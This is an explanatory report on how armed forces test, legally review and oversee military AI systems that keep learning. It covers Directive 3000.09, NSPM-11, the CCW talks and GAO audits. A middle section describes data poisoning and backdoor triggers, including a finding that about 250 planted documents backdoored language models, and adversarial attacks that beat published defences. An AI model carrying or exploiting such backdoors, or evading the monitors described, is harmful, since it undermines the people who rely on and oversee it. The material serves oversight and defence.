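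The number of ended agreements does not show how many involved AI, or whether anything valuable leaked through them. Research-security rules can protect unpublished code and the know-how that colleagues pass on in person, but not published methods, which a researcher at a listed university can still read on the day they appear.

### Would a review like the one for risky biology work?

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details. It changed its mind in 2012 after the teams revised their papers, and the journals published them.

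The US government introduced a review policy that year. It applied to federally funded projects that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and could produce any of seven kinds of effect, such as making a disease easier to transmit. For these projects, the institution and the funder had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, a presidential order paused federal funding for dangerous work of this kind and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

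Defence funders could borrow the idea of judging each experiment instead of the whole field. A reviewer might ask for extra safeguards only if a project would teach a system to avoid detection, select human targets or change its own safety limits.

The comparison fails in other respects. An altered virus is dangerous in itself and can escape by accident, but MAML's formula can cause harm only after someone uses it to train a system. Growing a virus takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas copying code takes seconds. Biology reviewers also have influence because the government funds so much of the research, while private companies pay for most advanced AI.

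A review can also come too early to detect a military use. A reviewer who read the MAML paper in 2017 would have found sine waves, simulated robots and photographs of everyday objects, none of which were on any list of concerns. The military purpose would appear only later, when another team replaced the photographs with radar images. A review at the grant stage would miss that change unless the team needed new approval before training on the new data.

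## How can a weapon that keeps learning be tested and reviewed?

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested, and learning changes that system. Armed forces can freeze the system, retest it after every update, approve a range of changes in advance, or monitor it in service. All four methods work much better when people make the updates between missions than when a weapon changes itself during one. Legal review has the same difficulty, because lawyers rely on test results to predict how a weapon will behave.

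### What a test result covers

Suppose testers estimate the failure rate, p(θ₀), of a target recogniser with initial weights θ₀. In service it learns from experience E, and an update rule U gives it new weights, θ₁ = U(θ₀, E). The commander needs to know p(θ₁), but the testers' estimate applies to the updated recogniser only if something limits how far U can change its behaviour, whatever E contains. Checking the code of U does not provide that limit, because an enemy may supply part of E.

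Establishing even a single failure rate takes a lot of testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 faultless trials. A system that changed every week would need about 156,000 a year. Simulators make that many trials practical, but the reliability of the results depends on the simulator. One system in DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme got very different scores in two simulators.

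Testers also have to choose when to score a learner, since a system built to adapt can look worse than its rival until it has adapted. They can test the learning process itself by putting many copies through different simulated lifetimes and looking at the worst results as well as the average, as the evaluators of Lifelong Learning Machines did. This gives evidence about U and not just θ₀, but only for lifetimes like those in the test, and an enemy would try to arrange a different one.

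### Freezing and retesting

The simplest answer is to freeze the model's weights, which keeps the test result valid for as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the model goes out of date, and its failure rate can rise even though its weights have not changed.

Offline retraining deals with the problem of a weapon changing after it has been tested, provided that someone retests each new version. British policy already requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. Retesting takes time, however. Lockheed Martin says it retrained a radar-recognition model within minutes, but if the tests took a week, pilots would still wait a week for the new version.

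Frequent retesting also gives inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. Under the 95% standard, a version whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers submit 20 such versions over a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testers can set a stricter pass mark, but that requires more trials. They also need fresh test scenes, because engineers who see the same ones every week will gradually fit the model to them, but fresh, labelled military data is scarce.

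### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally must return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

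A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method for making and checking them, and an assessment of their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it has to follow the plan.

A navy could write a similar plan for a sonar recogniser. The plan might allow retraining on new recordings of the same 20 kinds of object, forbid adding new kinds, and reject any update that lowers accuracy on any kind by more than one percentage point. Testers should compare each version with the one they originally approved. If they compared it only with the previous version, 15 updates could lower accuracy from 95% to 80% without breaking the rule.

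Medical software is easier to test and review than a weapon that keeps learning, because a hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had a tumour, and tumours do not adapt to avoid detection. Military planners have to anticipate the changes that an enemy will make necessary, which are the hardest to foresee. If they define the range of permitted changes narrowly, the system will need a new approval just when it has to adapt, but reviewers who approve a broad range will know little about what the system will do.

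A weapon could also check its updates against a stored set of test scenes and reject any that failed, which would allow some learning during a mission. But the scenes would go out of date, and an enemy who captured the weapon could study them.

### Monitoring in service

A monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs, a change in the pattern of outputs, or mistakes. Suppose a recogniser normally gets 2% of objects wrong and an operator checks 50 of its answers a day. The operator would expect to find one error a day, or three if a bad update raised the error rate to 6%. An alarm set at three errors would catch the fault on 58% of days, but it would also go off on about one in thirteen days when the recogniser was working normally. A lower setting would catch the fault sooner but produce more false alarms, and operators might start to ignore them.

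This also assumes that the operator knows the right answers, but in mine-hunting the operator often does not. For a weapon that attacks without further human input, the first visible error may be an attack on the wrong target. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing, though it helps detect changes in the world that testers missed.

### Why frozen weights do not fix behaviour

A language model's output depends on its weights, the current input and whatever the system has stored in memory. The memory can still change when the weights are frozen. If each of just 20 notes can be either present in memory or absent, the memory has 2²⁰ possible states, or more than a million, and testing the model with an empty memory covers only one of them.

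A system's behaviour can also change without a long-term memory. Dherin and colleagues showed that text in a transformer's context has the same effect on its output as a small change to its weights. A rule that requires retesting only when the weights change would not cover changes caused by long-term memory or by context.

Armed forces can control a system's memory the same way they control its software. They can wipe it after every mission, which returns the system to the state testers saw but discards what it learned. Or they can let the system propose notes and have a person read and approve them, which is slower. Tests should then include memories filled with plausible, outdated and false notes.

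A supplier can also change a model it hosts. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help with changes made by suppliers, but it does not cover changes the system makes to itself.

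### Poisoned lessons

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data a system learns from. Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, which ordinary tests can detect. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular mark on a vehicle, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The model can pass all 3,000 test scenes if none of them contains the trigger.

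The best-known case of a system learning bad behaviour from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. An attacker may need very little material to corrupt a model. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The bigger models had trained on far more text but were no harder to poison. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that more complicated sabotage would be as easy.

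People can inspect the data before a model learns from it if the model is retrained offline, but not if it learns in the field. Engineers can also record where each training example came from, limit how much one mission can change a model, and keep an earlier version to go back to.

Robust statistics also help protect a system from false lessons, but they slow its response to real changes, much as protection against forgetting can slow learning. Suppose a drone estimates the length of an enemy truck from 100 sightings. In 95 of them the truck is 7 metres long, and the other five are decoys 27 metres long. The decoys raise the average to 8 metres. The median, the middle value when the sightings are sorted by length, is still 7. But if the enemy brings in a truck that really is longer, the median will stay at 7 until about half of the sightings are of the new truck.

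Poisoning could also serve a political purpose, since an enemy would only need to make the weapon hit the wrong people once. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Secretary Hegseth that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents that lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases (Gallego (2026)).

### What DARPA's assurance programmes found

DARPA started its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to develop ways of checking learning systems continually, from design to use. One test case was an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Researchers from UC Berkeley and Boeing used software to search simulated runs for failures, varying conditions such as the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. They then retrained the network on images chosen to address the failures, and it performed better.

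Another team, which included Collins Aerospace, added a monitor to the aircraft. If the network's estimate of the aircraft's position looked unreliable, a simpler system took over and could slow or stop the aircraft. Engineers can check the simpler system by ordinary methods, so they do not have to prove that the network is always right. This is probably the programme's most useful idea for systems that change, since the monitor can stay fixed while the network learns.

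The idea depends on having a safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop. A weapon can protect bystanders by holding fire when it is unsure, but a ship's defences cannot wait while a missile approaches. A rule for "not a lawful target" is also much harder to write than one for "too far from the centre line".

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019, dealt with deliberate attacks, including poisoning. Its main public legacy is a set of testing tools, including Armory, a test bed for trying attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. The Pentagon's chief AI office began taking over GARD's work in 2024.

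Developers needed better tests because they had been too easily satisfied with their own defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an enemy who has studied it. Researchers have proved guarantees against some small, precisely defined changes to an input, but nobody has found the kind of general guarantee that GARD's name suggests.

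Two newer DARPA programmes address questions that GARD left open. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which began in 2024, is investigating whether mathematics can guarantee what a model can do across a whole class of problems, not just on the examples in a test. Such a guarantee might let testers say something about p(θ₁) without retesting from scratch. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which began in 2025, aims to build a permanent team that attacks military AI as an enemy would, using methods that include poisoning. DARPA has mainly published the aims of these two programmes, and the Pentagon has good reason to keep SABER's most important findings secret.

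### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, along with "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

The directive's most important clause for learning requires that, after a weapon's first operational tests, "any further changes to the system" go through appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Congressional Research Service, in its guide to the policy, gives machine learning as an example of something that could trigger new tests. The directive does not mention machine learning, but its wording is broad enough to include learned changes. It gives no guidance on how large a change has to be to require new tests, or how a weapon could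 be retested during a mission.

The more detailed instructions suit conventional software better. Testers have to look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. A drone might, for example, have four states (search, track, attack and return). Learning could leave these states and the permitted moves between them unchanged, but teach the drone to go from tracking to attacking when it sees a bus. On a narrow reading, the drone has no new operating state, so testers would miss the danger. The directive's definition also allows a broader reading, in which the weights are part of the state. Every learning step would then create a new state that needs its own tests, which would effectively rule out learning in flight.

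Other parts of the directive favour offline retraining. Testers must confirm that AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" and, before a weapon enters service, show that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. The Pentagon must also monitor changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon.

Some of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the previous approval. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Pentagon does not have to list the permitted changes, and what counts as a substantial difference is left to judgement. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.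 A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for notice to Congress within 30 days of any such waiver, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

Many of the systems closest to learning in service fall outside these controls.

| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Testing rules and usually senior review |
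| Jammer used only against equipment | Probably exempt from senior review |
| Unarmed boat that adapts to damage | Outside the directive |
| Agent that defends a computer network | Outside the directive |

These exclusions make some sense, since an unarmed boat is less dangerous than a missile. But they mean that the Pentagon's first systems that learn in service may be exempt from its best-known rules on autonomy. Other policies still cover these systems, including two testing documents that extend beyond weapons. The Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024, and a guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place earlier, followed in 2025.

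### The update due in September 2026

The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Nothing public shows that the Pentagon had issued the update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Nobody outside the government can say whether the next version will mention learning.

Experts disagreed about what to expect from the update. Crowell & Moring thought it could radically change the American approach. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. In the same article, a former official named Shanahan said he considered the deadline tight. Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed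 testing. Reducing testing would be particularly unwise for weapons that change, since each test's results already stay valid for less time.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the existing directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Others want it to cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the current definitions. The definition matters for weapons that learn because a targeting program can change what gets attacked even if the missile it directs never changes. At present, a program that only recommends targets to a person may not be subject to the directive's tests.

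Congress might settle part of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. The Senate committee's draft would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That requirement would also affect weapons that keep learning, though less directly than a rule on retesting, because human judgment is harder to exercise over a weapon that has changed since its operator trained on it.

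The memorandum separately ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials are to publish them only "where appropriate", so the methods that matter most for weapons may stay secret.

### When does a learned change make a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Lawyers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects on civilians.

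The findings of a legal review rarely change for a rifle, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets, one finding depends on how well the recogniser works, and learning can make the test results behind that finding obsolete. Under a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), existing weapons need a review when a modification alters their function. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews of modifications. Neither document specifies when thousands of small adjustments to a network's weights add up to a modification.

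It makes more sense to judge the change by what the weapon now does than by how many weights have moved.

| What the weapon learns | Is a new legal review needed? |
|---|---|
| To recognise the same tank more reliably in fog | Probably not, if tests show no new errors |
| To recognise a new model of tank | Yes, if the first review covered only named models |
| To attack people as well as vehicles | Yes, because the legal risks are different |
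| To attack at times when more civilians are nearby | Yes, because the likely effects have changed |

A harmful change in what a weapon has learned can be hard to notice. A drone that learned to attack vehicles at a busy crossroads would still be attacking the right vehicles, and its accuracy score might improve. To deal with this, reviewers could approve a weapon with firm limits on its targets, area, duration and learning, and require a new review before engineers change those limits. The limits would have to be in separate software that the learning process could not alter. This would work for a recogniser that learns between missions, but it would be much weaker protection if the recogniser itself decided what counted as a tank, because a weapon limited to tanks could still attack a bus if it had learned to classify buses as tanks.

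Speed is a problem even with offline retraining. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, call it a "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can. If lawyers had to repeat a full review after every update, commanders would be tempted to skip the review or the update. Approving a defined range seems the best compromise, with lawyers helping to choose the tests. A legal review does not make every later attack lawful. A commander must still take precautions based on what is known at the time, which is difficult if the weapon changed overnight and nobody has tested it since.

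### China's "evolution" and the Red Cross's predictability

China made learning part of its definition of an unacceptable weapon. In a 2018 paper for talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. They are lethal.
2. They carry out their whole task without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
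4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
5. They evolve, which means that they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The definition covers almost no weapons because a weapon must have all five characteristics. It would exclude a drone that learned new targets by itself but had a working off switch, as well as a drone that no longer learned but chose its own targets and could not be recalled. China could therefore support a ban on the weapons it defines while developing many other kinds of autonomous weapon. The fifth characteristic is still useful because it identifies a real danger that most definitions leave out, but it would be more useful as a separate rule than as one of five conditions.

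The definition would miss autonomous weapons already in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. He also argues that machine-learning systems can "adapt in real time". That is true in the sense that even a frozen model responds to new inputs, but nothing public shows that those drones learned in flight. His case for new rules rests on machines selecting targets, whether or not they learn.

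In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It also recommended limits on all other autonomous weapons, including on their targets, where and how long they operate, and how people supervise them.

This test is better than China's because it depends on the result rather than the mechanism. A frozen weapon could fail if its makers could not explain when it went wrong, while a missile that learned only to correct for a damaged fin could pass. The ICRC's wording sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so states would still have to agree on how much testing makes a weapon predictable enough. During the November 2026 talks, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

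### What opponents of new rules reply, and what the UN decided

Russia and the United States have argued that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. On this view, a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether or not it learns. Commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use, and legal reviews under Article 36 or a national equivalent provide the check on new ones. Opponents of a treaty also argue that a broad ban could block systems that are more accurate than the people they replace.

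The United States has instead offered voluntary commitments. A political declaration it launched in 2023 mentions "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI and calls on states to ensure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The declaration is more explicit about learning than Directive 3000.09, but it is not binding.

The argument from existing law is right about what the law requires, but it is weaker on how anyone would know whether a state was complying. States run their own weapons reviews and seldom publish them, and many are not known to have a formal procedure. A treaty could require specific steps, such as retesting a weapon after a learned change or locking its target types. It would not end the secrecy, though, and an inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether its weights had changed. To verify compliance with a rule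 on learning, inspectors would need records of each version as well as access to the weapon.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block the plan.

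The talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's summary blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding one.

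The expert group will continue working on the text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Meanwhile, each state decides for itself when a weapon has learned enough to need another review.

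## Who oversees AI research inside the Pentagon?

Few of the many people at the Pentagon and in Congress who can question an AI project can also stop it. Most formal checks apply to buying and using a system rather than to the research behind it.

Suppose a manager at DARPA wants to fund a target recogniser that learns new kinds of vehicle while a drone is in flight. Universities would do the early research, a company would build a prototype, and the Navy might then buy it. The table shows who could intervene along the way.

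| Who | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's leaders and programme managers | Research | Refuse or end funding |
| DARPA's ethics advisers | Research | Give advice |
| Human-subjects reviewers | Research on people | Block an experiment |
| The Pentagon's testing office | Before full production of a major weapon | Hold up production until it has reported |
| Inspector general | Any stage | Investigate and recommend |
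| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Any stage | Audit and recommend |
| Committees of Congress | Any stage | Propose cutting off the money or changing the law |

### Approving the research

A programme manager first has to persuade DARPA's leaders. The leaders use a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. He asked what a project was trying to do, what was new about it, who would care, what the risks were, what it would cost and how to test for success along the way. The question about risks usually means the risk that the project will fail, so a manager could answer it fully without considering what might happen if the recogniser worked.

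DARPA can end a research project at checkpoints such as the yearly "go/no-go" tests in the Transfer Learning programme. But that programme's first-year target measured only how much earlier practice helped, so a team could have passed with a system that nobody could safely control.

DARPA has also brought in outsiders to advise on ethics. The law professor Rebecca Crootof was its first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications of its work. Advisers can suggest a safer design while changes are still easy to make, but the programme manager can reject the suggestion. For the learning recogniser, they might propose a list of objects, such as ambulances, that it could never learn to treat as targets.

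### Experiments on people

Research on people needs more than DARPA's approval. Federal rules require an ethics board, usually at the university running the experiment, to approve most such research before it begins. A Pentagon official must then confirm that the study meets the department's own requirements before it can go ahead.

Ethics boards have a narrow remit. If volunteers operate a drone while researchers record their mistakes, only the volunteers count as research subjects, not the people a finished drone might attack. Under the rules, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. A board would therefore ask whether the experiment could injure an operator or expose personal data, but not whether it is wise to build a weapon that learns in flight. Many of the experiments on learning to learn used stored images or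 simulators rather than volunteers, so they probably needed no ethics review.

### Testing before production

Checks become stricter when a military service wants to buy a weapon. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is fit for combat. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon after a bad report, but Congress will know about the problems.

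The learning recogniser might never reach this stage, either because it costs too little to count as a major weapons programme or because the Navy buys it through a faster route that Congress created for software in 2019. Programmes on that route normally do not count as major, whatever they cost. The testing office can still choose to oversee them, but it needs the staff.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so the same workload would rise from more than two programmes per person to more than four. The military services run most tests themselves, so testing continued, but the office had fewer people to check the services' plans and results independently. Weapons that need retesting after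 every update would add to the office's work.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing policies. It presented them partly as a way to get weapons to troops faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### Auditors and Congress

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate a project at any stage and demand documents. In 2020, for example, an audit found that some military offices and contractors were not consistently protecting the data in their AI projects. The inspector general cannot cancel a project, and the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that needs access to certain secrets, such as operational plans. If the Secretary does so, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days.

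That arrangement depends on an inspector general who feels free to object. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

GAO is more independent because it works for Congress, but the Pentagon can ignore its recommendations. In July 2026 the Pentagon had 1,567 outstanding GAO recommendations, including 53 that GAO considered priorities, according to Legis1. Over the previous year or so, the Pentagon carried out 17 priority recommendations, and GAO took another 16 off the priority list for other reasons. GAO does have some influence, though. After one of its earlier reviews, the Pentagon included GAO's principles for accountable AI in its 2023 AI strategy.

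Congress has the strongest power because it controls the money. In 2003 it closed the DARPA office behind Total Information Awareness, a project to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. The inspector general criticised DARPA for failing to assess the effect on privacy, but only in December, after Congress had acted. Some of the research survived because a classified part of the law allowed certain tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Journalists later reported that the work had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA).

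Congress usually oversees the Pentagon's AI research by asking for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The act for 2026 created the AI Futures Steering Committee and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, calls for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. These clauses help Congress follow the Pentagon's work, but none requires congressional approval before a research project begins.

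### What secrecy changes

A classified project still needs money from Congress, but far fewer people can question it. Its researchers cannot publish freely, so most outside scientists cannot find their mistakes. The Lifelong Learning Machines programme released scores that showed how often its systems forgot, but a secret programme could have the same problem without anyone outside it knowing.

Classified research on people needs additional high-level approval, and researchers cannot waive informed consent, even though they sometimes can in open research. Testers, inspectors and GAO's auditors can examine secret projects if they have the necessary clearances, but the public may see only part of what they find.

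The most sensitive projects are special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with a security clearance. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about a new one at least 30 days before it starts, and report on these programmes every year. If the Secretary waives the normal report for an especially sensitive programme, only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee receive the information, normally eight people in total. They cannot discuss it publicly and may have few cleared staff to help them judge a technical claim.

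Secrecy can also make safety work harder for the people working on a project. In a GAO survey, the Marine Corps said tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A secret learning system might therefore get less scrutiny from its developers as well as from outsiders.

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that called outdated classification procedures a danger to the department's mission. The pilot could help release information sooner, but it would make oversight harder if the software labelled too much as secret.

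### The June 2026 memorandum

The main presidential policy on military AI is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. The White House text sets out four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** Agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced AI models without delay.
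- **Adaptation:** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI to their needs, and may build their own where commercial products are unsuitable. This means people adapting a product, not a machine that learns.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary should be able to disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
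- **Accountability:** Agencies must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

Most of the memorandum concerns buying and using AI. It directs agencies to prioritize research on reliability and control if Congress provides the money, but it does not create a new review of research projects.

The rule against unapproved changes does not mention changes that a system makes to itself, but other parts of the memorandum might cover some of them. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that learned on a mission with no radio link would seem not to meet that definition, because nobody could monitor or correct it until it returned. The ban on changes by adversaries might also apply, since an enemy could alter a drone by feeding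 it false lessons. But the clause appears to be a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so officials may never read it that broadly.

The clause also removes a possible outside check. A company that found a dangerous fault in its model could not switch the model off without the government's approval. This restriction makes sense because losing a model in the middle of a battle could lead to deaths, but it requires someone inside the government to be ready to act on the company's warning.

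NSPM-11 also repealed President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had listed prohibited uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" uses. NSPM-11 keeps some similar limits, but in more general terms.

A new policy on AI in national security systems was supposed to fill in the detail by 3 September. Trump told those writing it to stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing and human oversight of high-impact uses. The policy could therefore restore some of what the repeal removed. One of the bodies responsible for writing it is the Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

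The table shows the products most relevant to oversight.

| Product | Deadline | What the public could see by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No sign of publication |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September | No sign of publication |
| Annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Classified, so it may exist |
| Plan for computing centres and an AI test range | 3 September | Publication not required |
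| Joint strategy for managing AI risks | 3 October | White House review comes before publication |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October | White House review, then publication "where appropriate" |

The test range could be especially useful for systems that learn, but it depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum gives outsiders no enforceable rights, so they cannot use it to sue an agency that misses a deadline.

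Supporters think the memorandum combines speed with safeguards. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes its plans to update military AI policies and recruit more technical experts. Nguyen and Horowitz give separate, more cautious assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of the government developing its own ability to test models it cannot build, whereas Biden's approach relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. But Nguyen thinks the memorandum doesn't settle who decides what the military may lawfully do with a model. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation.

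Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum but worries about whether this White House will respect the limits that Congress and the courts set. The Electronic Privacy Information Center is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

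Horowitz's objection seems the most important for weapons that learn. NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for the AI they use, but they can exercise that responsibility only if someone tests the system and explains how it has changed. They may be unable to do so if the Pentagon has too few people for that work.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of which requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The Pentagon's chief AI office provides guidance, and the military services and other parts of the department put it into practice.

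Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete as of April 2026. In February the chief AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, which were supposed to include an AI ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

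A council that coordinates AI work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was trying to set up its own oversight and found it hard to learn what others were doing. The council has started meeting again, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet, so GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

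The services do much of the checking themselves, so these shortages do not show that any particular system is unsafe. GAO therefore asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents in four cases said none of the system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. In three cases, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs.

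The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for systems that learn, because a test before delivery cannot show what a system will learn later. However, GAO cautioned that its ten examples do not represent the rest of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. The Air Force raised the separate problem that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models. More staff would only partly help, because a reviewer also needs the right to see how the model works.

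The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. Carrying them out may be difficult while the department is shrinking. GAO found in another review that cuts to the civilian workforce since January 2025 had strained some offices, and that the Pentagon had no plan to study the lessons of the cuts.

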